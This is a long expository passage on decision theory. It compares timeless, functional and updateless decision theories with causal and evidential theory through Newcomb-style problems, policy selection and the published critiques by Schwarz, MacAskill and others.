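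In the graph for Louie's situation, his act follows X if he has the gene and E if he lacks it. The gene also directly affects his risk of abscesses. The graph has no arrow from the gene to X or E, because the gene determines which computation a brain runs but not what that computation outputs. It also has no arrow from X or E to the gene.

Let g be the probability that Louie has the gene, and suppose he evaluates the output of X. With E fixed at abstaining, the table gives these probabilities of death:

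X = chew: 0.89g + 0.11(1 − g)

X = abstain: 0.99g + 0.11(1 − g)

Chewing lowers the risk by 0.10g, so a TDT agent chews, as a CDT agent would. If X output "abstain", all carriers would abstain, and abstaining would no longer be evidence of lacking the gene. The thought "if I abstained, I would probably lack the gene" depends on imagining that X outputs "abstain" for Louie and "chew" for every other carrier.

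The predictor in Newcomb's problem bases its forecast on a model of the agent's decision, whereas the gene does not respond to the decision, so C has an arrow to the forecast but X has none to the gene. CDT agents that can bind themselves in advance also treat the two cases differently. Before the forecast, they would commit to one-boxing, but they would see no point in committing to avoid gum.

Solomon's problem is weaker evidence against EDT than it first appears. A person who notices his own craving for gum already knows that he probably has the gene, so his choice tells him little more. The theory as formulated in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* does not cover agents that cannot observe their own utility functions. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend that philosophers abandon the smoking version. In a population of EDT agents, none would smoke, so the correlation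 that deters them would not exist. XOR blackmail is a better test, because an EDT agent pays the blackmailer even with full self-knowledge.

### Known facts that the agent recalculates

A TDT agent conditions on its observations, yet it pays the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker. Once in the city, it knows it has been rescued, but the rescue is downstream of C because the driver predicted C's output. When the agent sets C to "refuse", it recalculates the rescue and finds that the driver would have left it in the desert. It needs no prior promise or other commitment. In XOR blackmail, the letter is downstream of C but the termites are not. Paying therefore affects whether the letter arrives but does not protect the house, so a TDT agent refuses.

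In counterfactual mugging, the coin's result does not depend on C, so an agent that has conditioned on heads keeps heads in every hypothetical. Setting C to "pay" changes the predictor's forecast, but that forecast affects the payoff only on tails. With tails ruled out, paying only costs the agent money, so it refuses, as CDT and EDT agents do. TDT therefore handles problems in which the agent's choice influences its past, but not those in which the benefit occurs in a branch that the agent's evidence has ruled out.

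### Functional decision theory

Functional decision theory moves the observation to a different part of the formula. Let F(h) be the node for the output of the agent's decision function when its input is the history h. In the notation used for CDT and EDT, Yudkowsky and Soares define the rule as

FDT(h) = argmax_a E[U | do(F(h) = a)]

The corresponding formula for CDT is argmax_a E[U | h, do(a)]. An FDT agent intervenes on the output of a function rather than on a physical act, as a CDT agent does. It also uses the observation h only to determine which node to set, without conditioning its probabilities on h.

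Unlike TDT's formula, FDT's does not condition on what the agent knows. In counterfactual mugging, an FDT agent that sees heads chooses the value of F(heads) by weighing the outcomes for both heads and tails. This is the same calculation it would make before the toss, which favours paying, so it pays.

Yudkowsky and Soares work through Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, using a predictor that is 99% accurate. An agent that sees a full box sets F(full). Let q be its probability of taking both boxes if it sees the large one empty:

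EU(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000q = 990,000 + 10q

EU(both boxes) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000q = 10,010 + 990q

An agent that sees an empty large box has no reason to leave the $1,000, so q should be 1. The expected payoff is then $990,010 for taking only the large box when it is full and $11,000 for taking both. Although the agent can see the million, it evaluates taking both boxes by considering a hypothetical in which the predictor would probably have left the large box empty.

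FDT as defined in 2017 is an updateless rule, but its formula chooses one output at a time. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a note that they prefer a version that chooses a whole policy. CDT, EDT and FDT agree when the agent's act is correlated with the rest of the world, apart from the decision function itself, only through the act's effects.

### The missing rule for drawing the graph

Both TDT and FDT need logical counterfactuals, which are claims about what would follow if a fixed computation had a different output from the one it has. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted an operator that takes any mathematical statement and revises the agent's probabilities as if the statement were true. Such an operator could give, for example, the probability of the Riemann hypothesis if the twin prime conjecture were false. Yudkowsky and Soares did not know how to define it, so their formula takes a finished graph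 as an input.

CDT also requires a graph, and Soares and Fallenstein note that the modeller must already decide which of a machine's many transistors make up "the agent's action". A graph for TDT or FDT must also separate algorithms from the physical processes that run them. The modeller needs a way to recognise the same program when it is written in another language or has been deliberately scrambled. The modeller must also look beyond exact copies, because the opponent that matches the agent 80% of the time is not a copy but still needs an arrow from C.

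Even with all the nodes in place, Soares and Fallenstein do not see how to define the effect of changing one node on the others. If C changes, a program that uses C changes too. It is much less clear what happens to a program that does not refer to the agent but whose output correlates with C, or to another agent that acts on a rough model of the first.

Part of the difficulty is that causal graphs suit noisy mechanisms better than proofs. Suppose A leads to B, B leads to C and C leads to D. If these are physical causes, each link can fail, so someone who knows A can still learn about D by checking C, whereas if they are logical implications, knowing A already proves D. For the simplest cases, Yudkowsky adopts the convention of giving computations with provably equal outputs a single node and drawing an arrow from the agent's node to an imperfect predictor. He calls his reasoning for the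 arrow somewhat ad hoc and expects to have to discard it if it ever leads to absurd results.

*Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* defends TDT by arguing that CDT is no better off, since its advocates also assume that the right hypotheticals are available. This defence is weaker when CDT is combined with Pearl's theory, which explains how to work out causal structure from observation and experiment. In 2017 Yudkowsky and Soares knew of no comparable account for logical dependence, and they called the lack of one perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT.

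Gary Drescher welcomed TDT in 2009 as more promising than any other decision theory he knew of, including his own. In February 2010 he asked on LessWrong which computations count as dependent on the agent's computation, C. He gave a counterexample to the plausible rule that another computation depends on C if learning C's output would let the agent infer something about the other's output. The counterexample is a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The predictor picks a distant digit of pi, which the agent cannot calculate, and fills the large box if either the agent would take only that box on seeing it full or the digit is zero, but not both.

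Suppose the agent sees a full box. If it takes one box, it can infer that the digit is not zero, and if it takes both, it can infer that the digit is zero. The digit therefore depends on C under the proposed rule, so the agent draws an arrow from C to the digit, concludes that the box would be full either way, and takes both boxes for the extra $1,000. Assuming that the agent takes the $1,000 whenever the large box is empty, the expected value in advance of a policy of one-boxing on a full box is 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 1,000 = $900,100. The expected value of two-boxing is 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = $101,000. An EDT agent makes the same mistake in XOR blackmail, where the unknown fact is the presence of termites instead of a digit of pi.

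Yudkowsky's 2010 paper contains a test that would remove the arrow from the agent's computation to pi. He draws an arrow only from the agent to the predictor because changing the agent's computation would change the prediction, but changing the prediction would not change the agent's behaviour. Changing the agent's computation would not change pi, so the test gives the right answer here. But it relies on already knowing what would change if the agent's computation were different, which the graph was meant to supply. The second of Soares and Fallenstein's two attempts uses no graph and searches for formal proofs of what follows from each possible output.

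## Updateless decision theory: choosing a whole input-output mapping

Dai's updateless decision theory describes the world with programs instead of a causal graph. The agent is a program, each possible world is a larger program that may call it, and the agent decides what to return when called. Dai's first version, UDT1 (2009), picks one output for the input it has received, while UDT1.1 (2010) picks outputs for all possible inputs together and then returns the one for the input it received.

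### UDT1: the agent as a subroutine

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai considers a decision algorithm S that can read its own source code. S receives a string X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return a string Y. To choose Y, S has to work out what would follow if it returned Y on input X instead of some other string Z.

If S returns Y on input X, then any program that calls S on X receives Y, and someone who knows the rest of that program can trace how it runs. The choice of Y also has logical consequences for programs that never call S, for example those containing a different subroutine that always gives the same output as S, or only the first bit of it. A predictor's forecasting routine is another example, because its result depends on what S would return.

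On this view, the physical universe is a program that runs S inside it. S may not know which program that is, so S's designer gives it a list of world programs P1, P2, … and preferences about how they run. A program's execution history is the full record of its run.

McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, restates the theory in exact notation. To specify a UDT1 algorithm, one needs:

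- a set of possible inputs X and a set of possible outputs Y
- for each program Pi, a set of execution histories that it might produce
- a utility function U that assigns a number to every list E = ⟨E1, E2, …⟩ containing one execution history for each program
- a "mathematical intuition" M, where M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the programs would produce the histories in E if the algorithm returned Y on input X

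For any given X and Y, the probabilities M(X, Y, E) sum to one. The algorithm calculates

EU_X(Y) = Σ_E M(X, Y, E) · U(E)

for every possible output and returns the one with the highest value. In this formula, E is a list of histories and not the expectation operator used earlier.

M expresses uncertainty about how the programs run. Uncertainty about which program is the real world belongs in the utility function. If the agent's preferences about one program do not depend on what happens in the others, its utility function can take the form

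U(E) = Σ_i w_i · U_i(E_i)

where w_i is the prior probability of program Pi and U_i is the utility of its history. The weights w_i stay the same whatever input arrives. In counterfactual mugging, for instance, the tails world keeps its weight of one half after the agent sees heads, so a UDT1 agent pays a sufficiently accurate predictor.

### How updating emerges in the urn example

Dai uses an urn containing five red and five white balls to show that an agent that never revises its weights can still behave as if it updated on experience. The world program draws the balls one at a time without replacing them. Before each draw, it calls S with the list of colours drawn so far, and S returns a probability p that the next ball is red. The score then changes by log2 p if the ball is red and by log2(1 − p) if it is white. Both quantities are at most zero, and a confident wrong prediction lowers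 the score the most.

The ten balls can come out in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, and the agent wants the highest average score across all of them. Take a history h after which r red balls remain among m balls in total. Suppose N of the orders begin with h. A share r/m of those orders continue with a red ball, so returning p on input h contributes the following amount to the sum of the scores:

N · [(r/m) · log2 p + (1 − r/m) · log2(1 − p)]

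This is largest at p = r/m, whatever N is. A Bayesian agent would also predict r/m, after discarding the orders that do not begin with h and rescaling the rest, which amounts to dividing by N. S can skip that step because the program never calls S with h in the other orders, so the output for h does not affect their scores.

In Dai's sample run, the first seven balls are red, red, white, white, red, red and red. S gives red a probability of 1/2, 4/9, 3/8, 3/7, 1/2, 2/5 and 1/4 on these draws, then zero on the last three, which are all white. The final score is about −7.98. Every other order gives the same score, because the 252 possible colour sequences are equally likely and log2(1/252) is about −7.98. A program that always predicted 1/2 would score −10.

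The resemblance to updating holds because the predictions in this example do not influence the draws and S receives each history at most once. Counterfactual mugging lacks the first feature, and the absent-minded driver lacks the second. In *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, AlephNeil (2010) reduces UDT's advice for such cases to choosing the strategy with the greatest unconditional expected utility.

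### The game that UDT1 loses

The rule Dai specified for UDT1 compares single outputs, but when he described its solutions to particular problems, he often wrote as if it searched for the best complete function from inputs to outputs. In the urn example, he suggested generating random functions from histories to predictions and comparing their average scores. He had assumed that choosing each output well would produce the best function, because UDT1 accounts for the logical links between each choice and the others. In February 2010 he published a counterexample to this assumption.

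An agent learns that it has just been copied and that the two copies are numbered 1 and 2. Each copy knows its own number and must choose option A or B without communicating. If they choose different options, each gets $10. Otherwise, they get nothing.

Suppose the agent is copy 1. Let r be the probability, according to M, that copy 2 would choose B if copy 1 chose A. The game treats A and B alike, so by symmetry r is also the probability that copy 2 would choose A if copy 1 chose B. The two options therefore have equal value:

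EU_1(A) = 10r

EU_1(B) = 10r

Dai considers the two extreme cases. If the copies' choices must match, r is 0 and the agent expects nothing from either option. If their choices must differ, r is 1 and it expects $10 from either. The agent is indifferent in both cases, so it might as well choose A. Copy 2 reasons the same way about its own input and also chooses A, so both copies get nothing. Their matching choices also show that the assumption that they must differ was false.

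A person would solve this game easily, for example by deciding that copy 1 takes A and copy 2 takes B. Dai argued that an algorithm cannot find this solution by considering logical correlation alone. The solution is a mapping from inputs to outputs, and UDT1 has no step that compares mappings.

### UDT1.1

UDT1.1 adds that step. It puts its input aside and evaluates every mapping f that it could implement. In McAllister's notation, M now takes only two arguments, and M(f, E) is the probability that the programs would produce the histories in E if the algorithm implemented f:

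EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) · U(E)

The algorithm finds the mapping f* with the highest expected utility and, on input X, returns f*(X). As McAllister notes, the search for f* does not use the input, so the algorithm can run it once and store the result.

The game with numbered copies has four mappings:

| Output on input 1 | Output on input 2 | Payoff to each copy |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
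| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

The last two mappings tie for best. Both copies run the same comparison and break the tie the same way, such as by taking whichever is listed first. Copy 1 then returns A and copy 2 returns B, and each gets $10. If each copy broke the tie with its own coin toss, they would choose different options only half the time and earn $5 each on average.

A comment under *Towards a New Decision Theory* describes a similar procedure. With enough time and computing power, the creator of S could have written a table listing the best output for every possible input. When S receives X, it returns the entry that this table would contain for X.

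The repair works because both copies have the same source code and preferences. Agents that differ in either respect may not arrive at the same mapping. Dai concluded that if logical correlation cannot always coordinate copies of a single agent, it seems too weak to guarantee a good and fair outcome among different agents. He suggested that they might instead need an explicit, fair way to merge their preferences.

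### Poor equilibria with a common payoff

The numbered copies illustrate a more general problem. We can treat the agent's response to each input as the move of a separate player, with every player's payoff being the expected utility under the prior. The best mapping is then a Nash equilibrium, which means that no player can raise the payoff by changing only its own move. But worse mappings can be equilibria too, and an agent that considers one move at a time may have no reason to leave them.

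Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, consider CDT agents that suspect they are simulations inside a predictor's forecast. Suppose such an agent faces Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor and assigns probability one half to being the simulation. If it is the simulation, one-boxing causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. If it is the real agent, one-boxing costs it $1,000. One-boxing is therefore worth 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500 more in expectation than two-boxing, so the agent takes one box.

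One of their harder examples is a prisoner's dilemma between Dorothea and her twin Theodora. Theodora wakes twice, without remembering the earlier waking, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea's payoff is 3 if both twins cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only she cooperates. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates on each waking with probability

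F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

Cooper and colleagues show that Dorothea can account for this formula by imagining that Theodora runs three simulations of her on each waking. Theodora does what the majority of the simulations do with probability 5/6, and the opposite otherwise. Dorothea's expected payoff works out as

V(p) = 3F(p)² + 2(1 − p)

This is largest at p ≈ 0.88, where it is about 2.19. Always defecting is worth only about 2.08, but a CDT agent who always defects sees no reason to change. If she is the real Dorothea, cooperating lowers her payoff by 2. If she is one of the simulations, the other two in her group defect, so her vote cannot change the majority.

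Cooper and colleagues prove that if the dependence function is differentiable and a CDT agent has suitable beliefs about which instance it is, the policy that is best in advance is always among those the agent can consistently follow. In Dorothea's case, a worse policy is among them too. When the dependence function has sudden jumps, some problems allow no reasonable beliefs of this kind that make CDT compatible with the best policy.

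UDT1 avoids Dorothea's trap because she and the simulations all receive the same input. A single output therefore determines what they all do, and UDT1 can compare the values of V(p) directly. It has trouble only when instances that need to coordinate receive different inputs, as the numbered copies do.

### UDT1.1 as a choice of policy

In the notation for policy-dependent environments, UDT1.1 chooses

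π* = argmax_π Σ_z P(z | π) · U(z)

and performs π*(h) when it reaches the history h. The history h replaces the input X, and the policy π replaces the mapping f. The probability P(z | π) does the work of M.

Making the environment depend on the policy also prevents a contradiction. Suppose a predictor must fill a transparent box if and only if the agent will leave the $1,000. If the agent leaves the $1,000 only when the box is empty, the prediction will always be wrong. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, recommend treating an accurate prediction as dependent on the agent's decision rule rather than its decision. The predictor can then forecast what the agent would do on seeing a full box, which the agent's policy fixes.

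Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, argue that choosing policies can only help, because an agent that compares policies can still choose to act as if it conditioned on its observations when that is best. This holds for expected utility judged in advance, but an agent that follows the best policy can still lose in the branch it is in.

The designer has to supply the formula's prior over world programs, and it is unclear which programs to include. Dai's proposed default is the physicist Max Tegmark's Level IV multiverse, in which every mathematical structure exists physically. The agent would then need preferences over all of mathematics, or at least over the parts that depend on its decisions and that it can reason about.

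The utility function U assigns numbers to the execution histories of programs, but people have preferences about the physical world. Dai calls translating those preferences faithfully into U a major open problem.

The designer must also supply the logical consequences of each policy, and TDT and FDT leave the same gap in their graphs. In Dai's version, M must supply these consequences, but McAllister points out that the formalism does not specify how much of the programs' source code M can read. The notation P(z | π) makes the rule look more complete than it is, because P already contains the consequences of every policy. Dai also regarded expected utility as a placeholder for the right way to handle mathematical uncertainty. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that the sets of possible observations and actions are also assumptions.

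### Two axes for classifying decision theories

An agent that chooses policies still needs a way to work out the consequences of each policy. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a problem they call retro blackmail. A researcher steals a copy of a wealthy agent's original source code. She can release a virus that will cost her and the agent $150 million each unless the agent pays her $100 million. She will release it only if she is confident that the agent would pay. The agent can modify itself after the theft but before she decides whether to release the virus.

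An agent known to refuse would never face the virus. But a CDT agent assumes its present choice of policy has no causal effect on what the researcher learns from the stolen code. If the agent is certain that the researcher expects it to pay, it prefers a policy of paying, which loses $100 million instead of $150 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that such an agent could be willing to spend $49 million to avoid a modification that would make it refuse. To refuse, the agent has to treat the stolen copy's behaviour as a logical consequence of its own policy.

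MacDermott and colleagues separate the choice of policies from the treatment of consequences using mechanised causal graphs. These extend ordinary causal graphs by giving each variable a mechanism, a second variable that determines how the first responds to its causes. The mechanism of the agent's decision is its decision rule, which is its whole policy π in a problem with one decision. In Newcomb's problem, π has an arrow to the decision and also influences the forecast. Setting π therefore changes both, while setting the decision directly cuts the arrow from π and leaves the forecast unchanged.

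One axis of their classification concerns how a theory calculates expected utility. An evidential theory conditions on the option. A causal theory intervenes on it in a graph of physical causes, and a functional theory intervenes on it in a graph that also contains logical links. The other axis distinguishes updateful theories, which choose an action a and condition on the observation h, from updateless theories, which choose a policy π and do not condition on h. With E standing for expectation again, the quantities to maximise are:

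Updateful evidential: E[U | h, a]

Updateful causal or functional: E[U | h, do(a)]

Updateless evidential: E[U | π]

Updateless causal or functional: E[U | do(π)]

The causal and functional formulas look identical because the difference lies in the graph. MacDermott and colleagues compare the six theories on three problems:

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes, both full | Prisoner's dilemma with a copy |
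|---|---|---|---|
| Updateful evidential (EDT) | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateful causal (CDT) | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateful functional | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless evidential | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless causal | One box | One box | Defect |
| Updateless functional (FDT) | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Updateful and updateless theories give different answers when the boxes are transparent. An agent that conditions on seeing a full box treats the forecast as fixed, so changing its policy can no longer affect its payoff through the predictor. If it stops conditioning but still chooses only its act, its choice does not affect the forecast either. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that, to act as it would have committed itself to act, an agent must both choose its decision rule and not condition on what it observes.

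The dilemma with a copy distinguishes updateless CDT from the other two updateless theories. Updateless CDT uses a graph of physical causes, in which intervening on the agent's policy does not change the copy's policy.

Updateless CDT's answer in Newcomb's problem depends on how the predictor works. It takes one box because the causal graph makes the forecast an effect of the agent's policy. If the predictor had used an old copy of the source code, as in retro blackmail, intervening on the present policy would not change the forecast. Cooper and colleagues make a similar point about a forecast based on an agent's DNA at birth. A CDT agent that chose its policy at any time after birth would still take both boxes.

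In the classification, TDT is closest to updateful functional theory but does not fit it exactly. A TDT agent would take only one of two full transparent boxes, for the same reason that it pays the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker.

The classification also simplifies FDT by treating it as choosing the whole decision rule, although the 2017 formula chooses single outputs, as UDT1 does.

Dai's theory is harder to classify. MacDermott and colleagues report that he intended it to be evidential, but they prefer to group it with FDT because both seem intended to capture the same notion of dependence. Soares has said that Dai hoped for an account that conditions on logical facts, without FDT's causal graphs.

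This difference could matter in the smoking problem. AlephNeil argues that a UDT agent smokes. The predictor in Newcomb's problem reads the agent's program without altering it, whereas the lesion is supposed to determine part of the program before the agent has any control over it. A UDT agent chooses the program afresh, so it discards the correlation between lesion and choice. A commenter agreed with the answer but thought reframing the problem to get it seemed like cheating. The objection has some merit, because AlephNeil reaches the answer by removing a stated feature of the problem rather than by applying the formula to it.

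MacDermott and colleagues think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, because the two seem to disagree only on problems, such as this one, that philosophers doubt are well defined. Updateless EDT also needs less information than FDT. An updateless EDT agent could learn its probabilities by observing how similar agents with different decision rules fare, and an updateless CDT agent could learn its probabilities from an experiment that randomly assigns decision rules. An FDT agent has no comparable way to learn the effects of a logical intervention.

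## Whether a policy should be judged before or after the evidence arrives

An updateless agent keeps to the policy that was best under its prior even after it learns which history h it is in. Its defenders need a reason to judge a policy in advance rather than at h, where the agent has to act. Their argument has three premises:

1. Agents that follow the policy with the highest expected utility under the prior do better on average than agents that do not.
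2. An agent that could bind or rewrite itself in advance would choose that policy.
3. If it would have been rational to bind oneself to an act, it is rational to perform the act when the time comes, even without having bound oneself.

The rational act at h is then π*(h), the act that the best policy prescribes there.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue mainly from performance. They say that supporters of every decision theory would be glad to hear that their daughter follows FDT, because FDT agents get more of what they want. They think it would be strange if parents had to hide the correct theory of rationality from their children. They also claim that an FDT agent needs no commitment device, since it always acts as it would have committed itself to act.

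### What counts as doing better

Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed the FDT paper for a journal, later published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He imagines a blackmailer who threatens to expose an agent's indiscretion, which would ruin the agent, unless it makes a single payment of $1. The blackmailer predicts people very reliably, though not perfectly. The agent will never face a similar situation again, so refusing has no value as a signal. An FDT agent still refuses, because the blackmailer would probably not have targeted an agent that refuses. Schwarz calls this insane, because the blackmail has already happened and the agent can no longer avoid it.

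Whether FDT recommends refusing depends on how often the blackmailer mistakes a refuser for a payer, as it did with the earlier demand for $1,000. If ruin costs $1,000,000, an FDT agent refuses to pay $1 only if the probability of that mistake is below one in a million. A commenter made this point against Schwarz, who replied that some fallible blackmailers are still reliable enough for FDT to recommend refusing. He is right, and an FDT agent that receives the demand from such a blackmailer accepts ruin to save $1.

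Schwarz also disputes that FDT agents do better. Among agents who have already received the demand, those who use CDT lose $1 and those who use FDT lose everything. FDT agents do better only if the comparison includes how often each kind of agent receives a demand. Schwarz accepts that an engineer designing an agent for a whole lifetime should consider that frequency. To test rationality, he prefers to compare theories across a wide range of decision problems, however the agent came to face them, but he concedes that he cannot prove his test is better.

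The premise about performance is therefore true by definition if "on average" means "under the prior", since π* is the policy that maximises that average. The premise gives someone who prefers to compare agents in the same position no reason to average under the prior instead.

The disagreement arises even when the predictor makes no mistake. Schwarz and a commenter worked out an example in which Alice predicts on Monday that Fred, who follows FDT, will return $9 if she gives him $20 and asks for the $9 on Friday. She therefore gives him $20. Had she found that FDT would not recommend returning the $9, she would have given him only $10. On Friday she asks for the $9, though she cannot take the money or harm him if he refuses. Fred returns it because $11 is more than $10. Alice's forecast was correct, but Fred already had the $20 when she asked and could have kept it all.

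FDT can also link an agent's choice to those of other people who use FDT. In Schwarz's Procreation case, a man knows that having children would make his life miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore tells him to have children, while a CDT agent declines and lives well. A commenter objected that the two agents face different payoffs, because only the FDT agent's existence depends on what his theory recommends. The objection weakens the case as a comparison of how well the two agents do, but FDT still tells a man who already exists to make himself miserable for the sake of existing.

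Schwarz suggests that another way to make agents cooperate and resist blackmail is to change what they care about. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, two clones each serve one year if both stay silent and five years if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten years. Suppose one clone cares about both sentences equally. If the other stays silent, her silence reduces the total from ten years to two, and if the other confesses, the total is ten years whatever she does. A CDT agent with these preferences can therefore stay silent without any theory of logical dependence. Similarly, a proud CDT agent may prefer exposure to paying a blackmailer.

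Such agents would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks situations like it practically never arise. His proposal shows that successful cooperation is not in itself evidence against CDT. But it doesn't address how an agent with fixed, selfish preferences can best satisfy them, which is what the dispute between the theories is about.

### When an agent would bind itself

Whether an agent would bind itself to the best policy depends on when it can do so. A CDT agent commits to one-boxing only if it can commit before the forecast. If an agent first hears of counterfactual mugging after the coin has landed, neither CDT nor EDT gives it a reason to commit. The premise that an agent would bind itself is safest when the agent can commit before anybody has predicted it and before it has learned anything relevant.

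William MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) that the best theory to install in an agent depends on what the world is like. He considers which theory he would want his child to follow. If long-dead predictors had filled some boxes and he did not know the contents, he would want her to follow EDT or FDT. If he knew the contents and she did not, he would want her to follow CDT. In a world that burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would want her to follow any other theory. He also points out that no human brain could carry out the calculations of CDT, EDT or FDT at every moment, so the best procedure to install would be a collection of rough heuristics.

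This is a stronger objection to installing FDT than to installing the best policy. The best policy already accounts for the dangers included in the prior, and a limited agent could follow it without calculating it. But a parent who knows what is in the boxes would judge the child's policy by the parent's own updated beliefs, so even a choice made in advance need not use the child's prior.

### The Bomb case

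MacAskill uses a case called Bomb to test whether a policy worth binding oneself to in advance is also worth acting on later. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and taking it means burning slowly to death. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put a bomb in Left only if she predicted that the agent would take Right. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion. She left a note saying that she predicted Right. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor.

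CDT and EDT agents pay the $100. To calculate the advance values, let L be the loss from burning to death, measured in dollars, and let ε be 10⁻²⁴. Assume that the forecast concerns what the agent would do on seeing the bomb, and that an agent finding Left empty takes it for free:

EU(take Left on seeing the bomb) = −εL

EU(take Right on seeing the bomb) = −100(1 − ε)

Taking Left is the better policy unless the agent values its life, L, at more than about $10²⁶. Below that value, an FDT agent takes Left even though it can see the bomb.

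MacAskill objects that this violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent that knows what each act will bring should choose the act with the highest utility, and it doesn't need expected utility theory to do so. MacAskill gives two answers to the possible objection that a good reasoner is never completely certain of anything: an agent is certain of whatever belongs to its evidence, and a similar principle would cover near-certainty.

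Abram Demski, who had commented on MacAskill's draft, defends taking Left as optimal under the probabilities that define the problem. He thinks a decision problem should come with a description of how agents get into it, and that we should compare agents across that whole process. Agents disposed to take Left almost always find it empty and save $100. On average, only one in a trillion trillion of them ends up seeing the bomb, as the agent in Bomb does.

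Critics reply that the agent is nevertheless in this unlikely situation. A gambler who loses a bet at excellent odds can still call it a good bet, but he placed it before he knew the result. The agent facing the bomb knows the result and has not yet acted. The odds explain why it was good to have the disposition to take Left, but not why the agent should act on it when it could pay $100 and live.

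Another of MacAskill's objections to judging by the prior is less successful. He imagines someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus but, having tasted both, now knows he prefers hummus. The prior seems to favour avocado. Demski replies that the prior is used to choose a policy, and the best policy is to taste both and then choose the one you like better. In an ordinary environment like this one, that policy gives the same result as updating.

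The description of Bomb also does not specify what the simulated agent saw. A commenter under *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* points out that if the simulation saw an empty Left box, the forecast did not depend on what the agent does when it sees a bomb. The best policy is then to take Left when it is empty and Right when it contains a bomb, and an updateless agent survives. The conflict arises only if the simulation also saw a bomb, because the agent then cannot tell whether it is the simulation or the real person.

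A selfish agent might reason that if it is the simulation, its choice doesn't affect its own welfare, and if it is real, taking Left will kill it, so it takes Right. UDT cannot represent this selfish preference because its utility function ranges over histories of the world and does not mark which person in a history is "me". The commenter considers this a problem for applying UDT to humans, who plausibly have such preferences, but not for designing artificial agents without them.

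Another participant answered that even the selfish person would want to commit to Left before opening her eyes. The commenter replied that she had made no binding commitment, so choosing Right is rational given her preferences, and the other participant agreed. For such a person, the premises about performance and binding can be true, but it does not follow that she should act as she would have bound herself to act.

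### Having the disposition, binding oneself and acting

The debate concerns three separate claims:

- It is good to be disposed to follow the best policy.
- It is rational to bind oneself to that policy when one can.
- It is rational to perform the act that the policy prescribes, even if one never bound oneself to it.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept all three for fair problems. David Gauthier similarly argued in *Morals by Agreement* that if a disposition is rational, the acts that express it are rational too. Schwarz notes that FDT closely resembles both Gauthier's proposal and Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory, and criticises the FDT paper for mentioning neither.

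Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, addresses the question by considering agents that cannot bind themselves. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne had described cases in which standard decision theory leads such agents through a series of choices to disaster. They argued that this does not count against a decision rule if the disaster strikes only agents that cannot bind themselves. The same defence would excuse a CDT agent that leaves Newcomb's problem with $1,000, since it would have taken one box if it could have bound itself before the forecast. Meacham suggests rejecting the defence. Under his cohesive decision theory, an agent should do what it would have bound itself to do, so the reasons for binding are also reasons for the act.

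MacAskill accepts the claim about dispositions but rejects the claim about acts. He distinguishes a standard of correctness from a procedure for meeting it. In chess, the winner is whoever checkmates the opponent, but a player does better by following rules of thumb than by thinking only about checkmate. MacAskill reads FDT as an account of the best procedure and CDT as a standard for acts, so he does not consider them direct rivals. He proposes applying CDT to everything an agent can evaluate, including acts, characters and rules. On this view, which he calls global CDT, it can be rational to be the sort of person who cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma, even though the act of cooperating is irrational.

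Global CDT can explain why someone would want to become a person who pays the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker. It has more trouble with counterfactual mugging when the agent first hears of the problem after losing the coin toss. An agent that evaluates its dispositions by its present beliefs then sees no benefit in being disposed to pay. A theory has to evaluate the disposition by the agent's earlier prior to recommend paying, and global CDT doesn't require this.

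A more conciliatory interpretation treats FDT as a theory of commitment rather than of rational choice. An agent commits now, in general terms, to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to. It later follows through out of loyalty to its past self, without claiming that the act changes the past or is rational in isolation. This interpretation accepts FDT's claims about disposition and binding but leaves the question of rational action to CDT or EDT. The agent still takes Left in Bomb, because its past self would have wanted that commitment.

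This makes the recommendation easier to understand, but it also makes it depend heavily on the agent having committed in advance. An agent that never made the general commitment has no promise to keep. A person who did make it may be unable to keep it when she sees the bomb, and the theory gives her no further reason to try.

Schwarz also rejects the claim about acts, and he accepts the claim about dispositions only in part. He thinks purely selfish agents in a world like ours might do better over their lifetimes with FDT, but this depends on the environment and on how one measures success. The main disagreement is therefore about whether reasons for having a disposition are also reasons for acting on it, so more evidence about which agents get richer would not resolve it.

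### Fair problems and problems that punish a rule

Even a supporter of the advance standard cannot expect one rule to do best in every problem. Yudkowsky and Soares describe "alphabetical decision theory", which picks whichever act comes first in the alphabet. It does badly in most problems, but a predictor could reward only the agents that use it. Similarly, for any rule R, a mind reader could pay $1,000,000 to every agent that does not use R and nothing to those that do. The payoff does not depend on how the agent acts, so agents that use R get nothing whatever R recommends.

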